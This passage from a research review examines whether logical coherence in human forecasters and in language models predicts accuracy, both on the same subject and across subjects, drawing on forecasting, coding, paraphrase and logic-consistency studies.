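They also calculated the weights in two ways. Weighting each judge by coherence on the question being answered reduced the average error by up to 21%. Weighting by coherence on the other 59 topics gave much smaller and less regular gains, which were noticeable only when students had judged the related statements with all the other topics in between. When the related statements came one after another, there was almost no consistent reduction in error.

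Spacing related questions apart helps because it makes coherence harder to fake. A student who knows that Armstrong was first on the moon will give consistent answers even an hour apart. A student who is guessing can make three neighbouring answers consistent, but if the questions are spaced out, will probably have forgotten the first answer before reaching the third. Coherence across spaced questions is therefore a sign that the student knows this particular fact, but it gives little reason to trust the student on a different one.

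The results were better for a task that depends more on skill than on knowledge. Collins and colleagues also used data from 2,858 people who read about an imaginary island with two species of turtle. The participants were given some probabilities about the turtles' genes and had to work out others, which they could do exactly with Bayes' rule. Weighting by coherence on the same estimates reduced the error by up to 38%. Weighting by coherence on a different type of estimate from the same task helped less but still helped in most cases, presumably because somebody who can apply Bayes' rule to one set of numbers can usually apply it to another.

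I think this difference between skill and knowledge is the most useful finding in the human research. Coherence on some questions helps predict accuracy on new ones when the same reasoning produces both sets of answers, but helps very little when the answers depend on separate facts. Collins and colleagues suggest that weights based on a person's answers to questions on the same topic might work better than weights based on all their other answers, as the local view would predict.

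Their data also show how coherence weighting can fail. Four people in the turtle experiments answered 50% to every question, which was coherent but wrong by about 25 points on average. With very strong weighting, larger groups sometimes did worse than medium-sized ones because they were more likely to include one of these people.

Fan, Budescu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments*, found that more coherent judges were more accurate. They also found that weighting judges by their coherence helped more on the questions used to set the weights than on unrelated ones.

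In *Developing and Validating a Method of Coherence-Based Judgment Aggregation* (2021), Ho wrote a separate test, the Coherence Forecasting Scale, gave it to online workers and members of a public forecasting site, and used the scores to weight their forecasts of real events. Keeping only a subset of highly coherent forecasters was the most accurate of the methods that relied on tests of coherence or numeracy. This is some of the best evidence that coherence on one set of questions can help to identify good forecasters on another. A purely statistical method of combining the forecasts, which required no test, did best overall, but the statistical methods were also more variable.

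### Coherence compared with ability and past accuracy

Coherence would be more valuable if it predicted accuracy better than an intelligence test does. Mellers and colleagues describe a 2012 study by Weaver and Stewart in which students' intelligence had an average correlation of 0.17 with accuracy and 0.28 with coherence. If intelligence were the only link between coherence and accuracy, they would correlate at about 0.17 × 0.28 = 0.05. A correlation that small would be hard to detect in most of these studies, so the larger correlations in the poker experiment probably have some other cause as well. One possible cause is effort, since people who rush through a survey are likely to be less coherent and less accurate.

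Skill with numbers could also explain part of the link between coherence and accuracy. In *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy*, Winman, Juslin and colleagues (2014) gave 213 Swedish adults 100 statements about geography and 50 conjunctions of those statements. People who more often rated a conjunction as likelier than one of its parts were also more overconfident, with a correlation of 0.39, and somewhat worse calibrated, with a correlation of 0.17. People with better numeracy made fewer of these conjunction errors, were less overconfident and were better calibrated. But controlling for numeracy lowers the two correlations only to about 0.35 and 0.11. Winman and colleagues used the same statements to measure confidence and to form the conjunctions, so some of the remaining link could be the kind of artefact that affected the snooker study.

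Past accuracy is the best predictor of a forecaster's future accuracy. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, analysed two seasons of a competition to forecast political and economic events, the first with volunteers and the second with paid online workers. They used early questions to predict how accurate each person would be on later ones. The ranges in the table come from three ways of scoring past accuracy.

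| Basis of the prediction | Correlation with later accuracy, season 1 | Season 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence and other personal characteristics | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Past accuracy | 0.28 to 0.41 | 0.48 to 0.55 |
| Both | 0.30 to 0.39 | 0.48 to 0.54 |

The personal characteristics added almost nothing once past accuracy was available. Weights based on them were also unreliable, lowering the group's Brier score by 12% in the first season but only 2% in the second. Weights based on past accuracy lowered it by 7% to 12% in the first season and 4% to 5% in the second.

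Himmelstein and colleagues did not measure coherence, so their results can be compared only roughly with those of the poker study. The poker study's correlations between extension errors and accuracy, 0.14 to 0.24, are similar to those Himmelstein and colleagues found for personal characteristics, even though the poker tasks were far more alike than a coherence test and a political forecast would be. Coherence is therefore unlikely to predict accuracy as well as a track record does.

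A track record takes time to build, however. Before any questions had resolved, Himmelstein and colleagues could judge forecasters only by their personal characteristics, which remained useful for the first few questions. After about 20 questions, past performance became the better guide. A coherence test can likewise identify promising forecasters before the answers are known, but it quickly loses its advantage over track records on subjects where the answers eventually become known.

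## Whether more coherent models are more accurate on the same subject

In most studies that compare language models, the more coherent ones are also more accurate on questions of the same kind. Two forecasting studies from 2026 report rank correlations of 0.91 and 0.85 between coherence and accuracy, well above those found in people in the poker and snooker studies. But each study covers only a few models, which differ a lot in general ability. Most of the studies also measure coherence and accuracy from overlapping sets of answers, which makes the link look stronger than it is.

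### Betting against stock forecasts

Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models, including recent ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to forecast a stock's return on the next trading day. They drew 100 pairs of a stock and a date from the second half of 2025, and showed each model the stock's last 60 daily returns but not its name. They divided the returns by their standard deviation and split them into four ranges: below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, and above 1. These ranges combine into 14 events that are neither certain nor impossible, such as a return below 0 or a return outside the range from −1 to 1. Each model answered the 14 questions in separate conversations, so it couldn't see its other answers.

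One particularly incoherent set of answers shows how the arbitrage profit works. The model gave a probability of 0.4000 for a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 for one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 for one between −1 and 1. The first two probabilities should add up to the third, but their sum is only 0.7833. At prices set by these probabilities, a bettor can buy a $1 ticket on each half of the range for a total of 78.33 cents and sell a $1 ticket on the whole range for 81.67 cents. If the return lands in the range, the bettor collects a dollar and pays out a dollar, and if it lands outside, no ticket pays. The bettor keeps 3.34 cents either way. Dividing this by the three tickets gives an arbitrage profit of 0.0111 dollars per ticket.

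Andrews and Sarkar used linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to find the most profitable of the many possible combinations of bets on the 14 events. They also prove that the arbitrage profit equals the smallest margin within which every probability can be adjusted to make the whole set coherent. In the example, raising the probability of each half by 1.1 percentage points and lowering that of the whole range by 1.1 points makes the three answers coherent.

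The most coherent model was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025, with an average profit of 0.002. Its answers were typically within a fifth of a percentage point of a coherent set. The least coherent was Mistral Small 3.2, with an average profit of 0.199, or about 20 percentage points. Average profit varied a hundredfold across the 15 models, while their Brier scores all lay between 0.197 and 0.216. The rankings by coherence and by Brier score still mostly agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

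This agreement is partly arithmetic, because the profit and the Brier score are both calculated from the same 14 answers. An average profit of 0.199 implies, by the dominance theorem, that incoherence alone adds at least 0.003 to Mistral Small's Brier score, about 15% of the gap between the most and least accurate models. The effect is negligible for GPT-OSS-120B.

The task may also link coherence to accuracy more closely than most tasks do. If stock returns followed a bell curve, a forecaster that knew only this would expect a Brier score of about 0.205 on the 14 events, roughly in the middle of the models' scores. Nobody can say much more about an unnamed stock's return tomorrow, so the models probably differed mainly in how well they turned 60 numbers into probabilities. A model that does this badly will be both incoherent and inaccurate. On a subject like medicine, a model can also hold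 false beliefs that are coherent. Andrews and Sarkar warn that their results are not direct evidence about other subjects.

Some models' training data may also include the outcomes, because it extends beyond the forecast dates. Andrews and Sarkar note that this could affect the accuracy scores of every model except GPT-OSS-120B. A model that recalled the outcomes would be perfectly coherent as well as accurate, so any recall would strengthen the correlation. Withholding the names of the stocks makes recall less likely.

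### How much the prompt matters

A model's coherence also depends on how one asks. Andrews and Sarkar tested this on GPT-OSS-120B by changing one feature of the prompt at a time:

- Adding a count of how many of the 60 returns fell in each range made the forecasts more coherent. Telling the model to do the counting itself and then apply its judgment made them much less coherent.
- Naming the company made them slightly less coherent, and adding a news headline about it had a larger effect in the same direction.
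- Irrelevant notes from the user raised the arbitrage profit by up to ten times. The worst were a user's gut feeling that the probability was around 70% and a remark about feeling optimistic, but even a mention of having had coffee that morning did some harm.
- Asking about an event and its opposite together made the answers more coherent, and asking all 14 questions at once removed almost all the incoherence.

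The last result is similar to the one for the students who judged statements about the moon landing. Their coherence was informative only when other questions came between the statements. A model that sees all 14 questions at once can adjust its answers to fit each other, so a coherence check probably reveals more when the model gets each question separately.

The arbitrage profit also depends on which questions the model is asked. When Andrews and Sarkar showed GPT-OSS-120B two stocks and added questions about both at once, such as whether both would fall sharply, the profit rose by 0.0024, more than the entire profit in the original test. Questions about a trading day two, five or ten years away produced profits of 0.007 to 0.008, about four times the original figure.

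These effects are large enough that models can be compared fairly only if they all get the same questions in the same form. Even then, a different prompt might change the ranking. Andrews and Sarkar did not test this, because they tried the variations on only one model.

### A looser test on world events

The other recent study, *The best forecasters agree with themselves*, used a much broader set of questions. FutureSearch, a company that sells forecasts, gave nine AI agents 1,430 yes-or-no questions about real events that had already happened. Each agent spent several minutes researching each question in a frozen copy of the web, where it could see only pages from before the forecast date.

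FutureSearch reports that the best agents rarely break the rules of probability outright, so it looked for forecasts that are logically possible but hard to believe together. In its example, an agent gives an 8% chance that Russia will invade a European country other than Ukraine and a 7% chance that it will invade Austria. These forecasts pass the consequence check because 7% is less than 8%, but they imply a seven-in-eight chance that Austria will be among the targets if Russia invades another European country.

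FutureSearch compared the consistency of nine AI forecasting agents. A separate AI model reviewed groups of related forecasts from each agent and changed those that didn't fit together. A larger average change meant the agent was less consistent. The agent built on Claude Opus 5 needed the smallest changes, 0.96 percentage points per question, and was the most accurate. The one built on Claude Sonnet 5 needed the largest, 2.04 points, and was the least accurate. Across all nine agents, the rank correlation between consistency and accuracy was 0.85.

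However, this measure depends on the reviewer's knowledge as well as the forecasts' coherence. Recognizing that an invasion of Austria is implausible takes some knowledge of geography and politics, so the reviewer may have been moving forecasts towards its own estimates. If those estimates are good, it will make smaller changes to accurate agents' forecasts even if coherence has nothing to do with accuracy. FutureSearch could test this by having the same model review each forecast without the related ones and measuring how much the forecasts still change.

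Two other facts call for caution. The review is a step in FutureSearch's own forecasting system, so the company has a commercial interest in showing that the review works. Also, Claude Opus 5's training data runs up to May 2026, and the questions cover May and June. FutureSearch looked for signs that the training data contained the answers and found none, but it treats the top agent's result as more provisional than the others.

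### Why some checks carry a signal and others don't

Paleka and colleagues ran the first test of this kind, on models from 2024. They built sets of logically linked questions from 242 questions on prediction websites and 1,000 that a model had written from news articles. For each of their ten rules, they compared the severity of each forecaster's violations with its Brier score on the original questions. They tested 14 forecasters on the website questions and 12 on the news questions, and some were the same model with and without step-by-step reasoning.

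The table gives the correlations between violations and Brier scores, using the version of the measure based on betting profits. Lower is better for both, so a positive correlation means that more coherent forecasters tended to be more accurate. The second column shows whether a forecaster would pass the check by answering 50% to every question.

| Check | 50% for everything | Website questions | News questions |
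|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | Fails | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Conditional probability with three events | Fails | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) | Fails | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conjunction | Passes | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | Passes | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Passes | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | Passes | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B) | Passes | 0.20 | 0.02 |
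| P(A) is the weighted average of P(A given B) and P(A given not B) | Passes | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| Limits on P(A or B) | Passes | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten together | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

A forecaster that always answers 50% fails three of the ten checks. On the news questions, these three have the highest correlations with accuracy, averaging 0.70, while the other seven average 0.03. On the website questions, the averages are 0.63 and 0.41. This suggests that a check is a better guide to accuracy when a forecaster can't pass it by hedging. A model that stays near 50% whenever it knows little will do well on the negation check but not on the conditional probability check.

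None of the forecasters answered 50% to everything, so this can only be part of the explanation. Conditional questions also require a forecaster to work out how one event affects another, which is useful for all forecasting. The negative correlation for negation might arise because the measure penalises errors near 0% and 100% more heavily, which puts forecasters that are confident and right at a disadvantage. With only 12 forecasters, it could also be due to chance.

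The choice of measure also makes a large difference. Paleka and colleagues also scored violations relative to the random error expected from a forecaster that estimates each probability from a limited number of simulated cases. On this measure, the correlation for all ten checks together rises to 0.85 on the website questions and 0.66 on the news questions. For the weighted-average check on the website questions, it rises from 0.20 to 0.77 for the same answers. The highest correlation for a single check, 0.92, is probably partly luck, since it is the largest of 40 across the two measures and two sets of questions.

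A newer benchmark shows how much hedging can inflate a coherence score. *JevBench* (Feng, 2026) tested 21 small models that read a short text, such as a customer's email, and give probabilities for the possible answers to questions about it. A dummy model that ignores the text and gives every possible answer the same probability passes the tests for 41 of the benchmark's 50 rules. It scores 89.4 out of 100 for coherence, compared with 83.9 for the best real model, but its accuracy is 39.8%, no better than guessing.

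The dummy model fails the rules that can't be satisfied just by spreading probability evenly. If a question has four answers, the dummy gives each 25%. When a tester merges two of them, the merged answer should get 50%, but the dummy gives each of the three resulting answers a third. Feng also points out that anyone can move a real model towards the dummy by flattening its probabilities. The most likely answer remains the most likely, so accuracy stays the same while coherence approaches 89.4. A developer could therefore improve a model's coherence score without making it better at the task.

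### Programs that disagree

Code allows a stricter version of the test, because a computer can check whether two answers agree. If a model writes two programs for the same task and they give different outputs for the same input, at least one of them must be wrong. In *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025) had 16 models write ten programs for each of 590 short Python tasks, and ran the programs on 1,000 inputs per task. The tasks came from two standard benchmarks, MBPP and HumanEval, which include correct solutions for comparison.

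A model's programs disagreed with each other on 69% of the MBPP tasks where it made errors, and on 66% of those in HumanEval. Disagreement never gave a false alarm, because correct programs can't disagree. But when a model's programs for a task all agreed, they still gave a wrong output 19% of the time on MBPP, compared with 30% over all tasks, and 5% of the time on HumanEval, compared with 11%.

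These results give an estimate of the coherent errors. In MBPP, two programs by the same model disagreed 12% of the time on average, and the error rate was 30%. Even if both programs were wrong whenever they disagreed, those cases would account for only 12 of the 30 points, so both programs gave the same wrong output in at least 18% of comparisons. In some of these cases, the task description may have been ambiguous, and the model may have consistently chosen a different reading from the one used in the official solution.

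Coherent errors were thus more common than visible contradictions, yet disagreement ranked the models very well. Valentin and colleagues ranked the models by the share of tasks on which each model's programs disagreed with one another, and compared this with a ranking based on the correct solutions. The rank correlation was 0.92 for MBPP and 0.94 for HumanEval. It was this high because the programs disagreed on a similar share of each model's faulty tasks. That share was between 69% and 74% for the three models the paper reports in detail, even though one of them, Ministral 8B, was much weaker than the others.

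Disagreement was less reliable for predicting which tasks a given model got wrong. Across tasks, the rank correlation between a model's disagreement and its error rate averaged 0.56 for MBPP and 0.69 for HumanEval. Disagreement also did not always rank models correctly. On MBPP, Gemini 2.5 Pro's programs disagreed less often than GPT-4o's but were wrong slightly more often.

The method might work less well for larger programs. Both benchmarks consist of short, self-contained functions, and Valentin and colleagues caution that their results may not generalise to more complex tasks or other programming languages.

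### Rewording and repeating a question

The simplest coherence check is to ask the same question in different words. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* did this with 34 models and about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, using five rewordings of each question. On average, models gave more than one answer to 15–30% of the questions, depending on the benchmark.

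Among models with at least 16 billion parameters, those that stuck to the same answer more often were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.79. Among smaller models, the correlation was −0.51, possibly because some of them picked the same option number, such as the first, for every question, however it was worded. Six of the small models have almost identical scores on all six benchmarks, always close to the 25% expected from guessing between four options, as they would if they did this.

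Consistency under rewording can therefore identify good models only after one has excluded those whose answers barely depend on the question. This is easy with an answer key for at least some questions, but without one, a very high consistency score could come from either an excellent model or a useless one. Even among better models, consistency can fail to indicate accuracy on questions that invite a particular mistake. Paleka and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Raj and colleagues that found almost no correlation between consistency under rewording and accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions.

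A related method is to ask exactly the same question many times. Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025), in *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*, tested the common assumption that a model's correct answers resemble its other answers to the same question more than its wrong answers do. They collected 30 answers to every question from older open models. The assumption held on average in all eight datasets, which covered answering questions, summarising articles and writing database queries.

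They also used the similarity between answers to predict which were right. One can measure such a prediction by the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Similarity reached 0.85 for questions about a text, 0.80 for trivia and 0.76 for database queries, while the probabilities that the model assigned to the words of its answer reached 0.75, 0.74 and 0.62. But the assumption held less well for a model with extra training on database queries, perhaps because its wrong answers had become more alike.

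The method fails when a model makes the same mistake every time. Tan and colleagues tested a similar method, which measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning. Across four models and two sets of questions, it scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied but only 0.36 to 0.54 on errors that didn't. A second model can help with these repeated errors. The larger Llama3.1-70B repeated Qwen2.5-14B's error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B got wrong in the same way every time.

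Asking a model linked questions can also reveal problems that repeating the same question misses. When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B their stock questions five times, 95% of its answers were identical each time, and averaging the five sets of answers made its forecasts only slightly more coherent. Most of its contradictions therefore came from stable responses to particular questions, not random slips.

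### Few models and shared causes

All these comparisons between models use small samples. The table gives rough 95% confidence intervals for the main correlations, calculated as if the models were independent.

| Study | Models | Correlation | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valentin and colleagues, MBPP | 16 | 0.92 | 0.74 to 0.98 |
| Andrews and Sarkar | 15 | 0.91 | 0.71 to 0.98 |
| FutureSearch | 9 | 0.85 | 0.31 to 0.98 |
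| Feng | 21 | 0.64 | 0.25 to 0.85 |
| Paleka and colleagues, website questions | 14 | 0.62 | 0.13 to 0.87 |
| Paleka and colleagues, news questions | 12 | 0.49 | −0.12 to 0.83 |

The real uncertainty is greater because the models aren't independent. FutureSearch's nine agents include two configurations of Claude Opus 4.8, and three of Feng's 21 models learned from the same 1.77 million training records. If closely related models have similar coherence and accuracy, each additional one adds little new information.

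In both recent forecasting studies, coherence distinguished more pairs of models than accuracy did. In Andrews and Sarkar's data, 101 of the 105 pairs differed significantly in arbitrage profit, but only 32 differed significantly in Brier score. FutureSearch could separate 26 of its 36 pairs by consistency and 22 by accuracy. This shows that coherence is easier to measure precisely, but it doesn't show that coherence ranks close competitors correctly. When two models are too similar in accuracy to tell apart, nobody can check whether the more coherent one is more accurate.

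Feng's results suggest that, among similar models, the more coherent ones are often not more accurate. The correlation of 0.64 between coherence and accuracy comes mostly from differences between types of model, because those with older or simpler designs tend to be both less coherent and much less accurate. The other 14 models, which all build on text-generating language models, have accuracies between 82% and 89%. Among these, the published scores give a rank correlation of only about 0.27, which could easily be chance. The three most accurate models rank seventh, tenth and fifteenth for coherence among all 21. A weak correlation is expected when accuracy varies so little, but a buyer would most want help when choosing between similar models.

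The by-product view could explain the stronger correlations, and Paleka and colleagues accept that general ability accounts for part of theirs. They also correlated the forecasters' Brier scores with error rates on the college-level part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The correlation was 0.55 for the website questions and 0.38 for the news questions, slightly lower than the correlations of 0.62 and 0.49 for coherence.

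If coherence and accuracy were linked only through ability, and MMLU measured ability perfectly, coherence couldn't predict accuracy better than MMLU does. The comparison therefore mildly supports the general view. But the differences are far too small to be reliable with 12 or 14 forecasters, and MMLU is an imperfect measure of forecasting ability, which also depends on how recent a model's training data is. Comparing models with the same MMLU score would be a fairer test, but would require many more models than any of these studies had.

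## Whether a model's coherence carries over to other subjects

Models that are more coherent on one subject are probably also more accurate on others, because language models differ from each other mainly in general ability. None of the studies described here correlates coherence on one subject with accuracy on another, but several measure closely related things. Within a single model, coherence on one subject is a much less reliable guide to accuracy on others. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 has the same overall consistency score with its reasoning mode on or off, but it fails most often on stacked negations when the mode is off and on statements about "all" and "some" when it is on.

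### A general factor in benchmark scores

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) applied factor analysis to the scores of 156 models on 10 widely used benchmarks. A single general factor accounted for 75% of the variation. If every benchmark depended on that factor equally, any two would correlate at 0.75. In people, the common factor in the six A-DMC tasks explained only about 20% of the variation.

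Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found an even stronger pattern among 19 models on five benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, coding and graduate-level science. A single weighted sum of the five scores accounted for 90% of their variation. Krakauer gives 40% to 60% as the usual figure for human mental tests.

One reason for the difference is that models vary much more in ability than the people in a typical psychology study. Krakauer's sample runs from Llama 2 70B, released in July 2023, to reasoning models such as o1-preview and DeepSeek R1. Later models are better at nearly everything, so scores on all the benchmarks rise together. To correct for this, Krakauer subtracted a linear time trend from each benchmark's scores. The component's share fell from 90% to 77%, but the average correlation between benchmarks was still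 0.71, so release date explains only part of the pattern.

Model size may explain much of the rest. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) argues that the dominant factor in benchmark scores is often a stand-in for the number of parameters. Larger models predictably do better on most benchmarks, but psychologists designed factor analysis for people, who have no equivalent of model size. Kearns built a statistical model in which size affects abilities and abilities affect scores. When applied to results from a public leaderboard, it fitted the data better than ordinary factor analysis, and the dominant factor disappeared.

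This criticism weakens coherence as an explanation of accuracy more than as a predictor of it. If size makes a model both more coherent about elections and more accurate about drug interactions, its coherence about elections still predicts its accuracy about drug interactions. But its size predicts that accuracy too, and anyone can look up the size of an open model. Neither measure helps much in choosing between two models of the same size and age.

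The general factor may also be weaker among recent models. On four benchmarks, Krakauer's main component captured 92% of the variation among eight models from the year ending in March 2024, 80% among seven from the following six months, and 64% among four later ones. The last figure is very uncertain because, with only four models, the main component must capture at least a third of the variation even if the scores are random.

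Some abilities may be almost unrelated. Krakauer reports a correlation of 0.04 between HumanEval, the coding test, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the general-knowledge test MMLU. But correlations in that analysis can come from as few as five models, which would give a 95% confidence interval of about −0.87 to 0.89. MMLU-Pro is also too new to have results for early models, so the comparison probably covers only models that were fairly good at coding.

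Krakauer also looked for specialisation by removing the general component from the five benchmarks. The ten remaining correlations averaged −0.24, and seven were negative. When five tests contribute about equally to a component, removing it leaves each model with five remainders that add up to roughly zero, so the average correlation between them has to be about −1/4. The positive correlations between competition mathematics and graduate-level science (0.59) and between school mathematics and coding (0.53) are more informative. If coherence follows the same pattern, it should carry over better within these pairs than between them.

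A narrow test can miss the general factor almost completely. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models three tests adapted from neuropsychology, and the models' average on these correlated at 0.86 with their average on standard benchmarks. But scores on one version of one test, in which a model must find the missing picture in a pattern, correlated with the benchmark average at only 0.09. A coherence check on one subject could likewise track general ability closely or hardly at all.

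### Rationality and logic puzzles

The closest equivalent of the human rationality batteries is the benchmark in *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025). It covers six fields: psychology, cognitive science, decision-making, economics, game theory and group behaviour. Across the 20 models tested, which date from 2022 to 2024, most correlations between fields were positive. The main exception was a part of the psychology score that includes a questionnaire about controlling emotions. That part correlated much less with the rest.

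Zhou and colleagues suggest that the tests in different fields partly measure the same thing, or all draw on basic abilities such as reasoning. Larger models also tended to score higher, so the pattern fits the by-product view as well as the general one.

Few of the tests measure coherence, though. The framing and conjunction problems do, but Zhou and colleagues, who took both from psychological tests for people, combined the results with those for other biases. Other parts of the score come from self-description, so a model can gain points by agreeing that it enjoys difficult thinking. In the game theory tests, a model counts as rational if it betrays its partner in a game where betrayal always gives it a higher payoff. Positive correlations between such scores are therefore weak evidence that logical coherence carries over between subjects.

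Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, measured logical consistency more directly, but only on one kind of problem. They gave 14 models 40 short arguments and asked whether each conclusion followed from its premises. For example, if all flowers need water and roses need water, it does not follow that roses are flowers. Each argument had four versions: the original, one with the premises in the opposite order, one with invented words such as "blargs", and one with both changes. A model was consistent on an argument if it gave the same verdict on all four versions.

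Across the 14 models, consistency correlated with accuracy at 0.88. But both measures come from the same answers, and a model that judges almost every version correctly is bound to be consistent. Six of the models were more than 95% accurate, and among the other eight, the published scores give a correlation of only 0.44, which could easily be chance. Llama 3.2 3B was the second most consistent of these eight, at 75%, but was only 59% accurate. It rejected most conclusions, and a model that rejected every conclusion would be perfectly consistent and right 52.5% of the time.

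Poddar and colleagues also compared accuracy on the arguments with rankings on LMArena, a website where users vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. Among 12 of the models, the more accurate ones tended to rank higher, with a rank correlation of 0.825. This suggests that models that are better at logic puzzles are also more useful in general, but the comparison measured accuracy rather than consistency.

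### Estimating the missing correlation

The correlation between coherence on one subject and accuracy on another can be estimated from correlations that researchers have measured. Let *a* be the correlation, across models, between coherence on elections and accuracy on elections. Let *b* be the correlation between accuracy on elections and accuracy on drug interactions. The correlation between coherence on elections and accuracy on drug interactions then has to lie between

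*ab* − √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)) and *ab* + √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²))

The middle of this range, *ab*, is the right value if coherence on elections predicts accuracy on drug interactions only through accuracy on elections. The table shows the formula's results for four cases.

| Case | *a* | *b* | Lowest | Middle | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency on syllogisms and LMArena rank | 0.89 | 0.825 | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.99 |
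| Coherence as in FutureSearch's forecasts, and a typical pair of benchmarks | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.99 |
| Coherence as in Paleka and colleagues' website questions, and a typical pair of benchmarks | 0.62 | 0.75 | −0.05 | 0.47 | 0.98 |
| Invented figures for a group of similar models | 0.40 | 0.40 | −0.68 | 0.16 | 1.00 |

The top row assumes that the rank correlation between consistency and accuracy across all 14 of Poddar and colleagues' models also holds for the 12 with a ranking. The next two rows combine results from different sets of models, and shared answers probably inflate the values of *a*. The figures are therefore rough, but they still suggest that, among models of very different ability, coherence on one subject is positively correlated with accuracy on others.

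The calculation can't distinguish the general view from the by-product view, because their predictions differ only for models of equal ability. The available results can't distinguish them either, because almost any correlation is possible when *a* and *b* are low (bottom row), as they tend to be among similar models.

### Different kinds of contradiction

It makes sense to check whether a model's coherence carries over from one logical rule to another before asking whether it carries over from elections to medicine. A model that handles double negatives well may still be bad at "if" statements. If so, its coherence on a new subject will depend on which kinds of sentence that subject involves.

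Gu and Chen's reformulation test allows such a comparison. It contains 350 families of five questions, a base question and four rewordings of it. In one family, the base question is whether the ground is wet, given that it is raining and that if it is raining, the ground is wet. One rewording replaces the "if" statement with its contrapositive, "If the ground is not wet, then it is not raining". Another uses a double negation, so the question becomes whether it is *not* the case that the ground is *not* wet. The table's row for each type of rewording gives the percentage of families in which a model got both the base question and that rewording right. The two GPT-5.4 models had their reasoning mode off.

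| | GPT-5.4-mini (OpenAI) | GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | o4-mini (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base question alone | 98.9 | 98.9 | 95.1 | 96.9 | 98.6 |
| Contrapositive | 72.4 | 93.8 | 92.8 | 95.9 | 98.6 |
| Double negation | 84.6 | 93.1 | 93.1 | 96.0 | 98.0 |
| Opposite question | 94.6 | 98.6 | 96.9 | 98.6 | 99.1 |
| "All" and "some" reworded | 90.0 | 91.7 | 93.3 | 83.1 | 90.0 |
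| Passive voice | 98.7 | 98.7 | 94.0 | 94.3 | 99.7 |
| All five questions right | 60.3 | 86.6 | 86.9 | 89.4 | 96.9 |

The whole-family score mixes coherence with accuracy, but this makes little difference for GPT-5.4-mini. The model failed 139 families and got only four base questions wrong, so in at least 135 of those families it answered the base question correctly and a rewording incorrectly.

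GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4 have the same accuracy on the base questions but differ by 26 points on whole families of questions. An ordinary accuracy test with only the base questions would not have shown this difference.

The ranking of the models also depends on the type of rewording. Gemini 2.5 Flash is second best on contrapositives but worst on "all" and "some". Claude Sonnet 4 is worst on the passive voice but best on "all" and "some". GPT-5.4-mini handles the passive voice almost perfectly but fails more than a quarter of the contrapositives. A model's results on simple paraphrases would therefore have been a poor predictor of its coherence on logical rewordings, even though all the questions are logic puzzles. However, with only five models, some of these differences may be peculiar to individual models.

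Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, found a sharper split. They tested models that had learned to predict text but had no further training as chatbots. Instead of asking questions, they measured how acceptable a model found different endings to a sentence, such as "dog" or "mammal" after "A Golden Retriever is a". Four of their five rules are illustrated below:

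- Implication: if "dog" is an acceptable ending, "mammal" should be too.
- Transitivity: if a Golden Retriever is a dog and every dog is a mammal, a Golden Retriever should be a mammal.
- Negation: "dog" should be acceptable after either "is a" or "is not a", but not both.
- Exclusive kinds: exactly one of "mammal" and "reptile" should be acceptable.

The fifth rule is like the fourth but concerns places, such as whether Paris is in France or Germany. A model passes an item if it is more likely to obey the rule than someone who accepts or rejects each ending by coin toss. The table shows the percentage of items that the smallest and largest models in each family passed.

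| Rule | Gemma 3, 270M and 12B | Llama 3, 1B and 8B | Qwen3, 0.6B and 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implication | 79.7, 45.2 | 68.7, 50.0 | 82.8, 64.1 |
| Transitivity | 81.0, 40.4 | 52.7, 35.2 | 76.4, 56.4 |
| Negation | 18.5, 19.2 | 23.1, 22.7 | 17.2, 20.9 |
| Exclusive kinds | 48.7, 54.7 | 64.0, 60.0 | 58.2, 65.9 |
| Exclusive places | 18.5, 23.8 | 31.5, 16.1 | 9.1, 12.6 |

Larger models did much worse on implication and transitivity, and their negation scores stayed low and roughly flat. Ignorance may explain part of this pattern, which seems to contradict the idea that coherence is a by-product of ability. Random guessing breaks the implication rule 25% of the time, because only one of the four combinations, accepting "dog" and rejecting "mammal", violates it. A model that knows nothing about Golden Retrievers and gives each ending a 10% chance of being acceptable breaks the rule only 0.1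 × 0.9 = 9% of the time, so it passes. A model that gives "dog" 90% and "mammal" 60% breaks it 0.9 × 0.4 = 36% of the time and fails, although it knows more.

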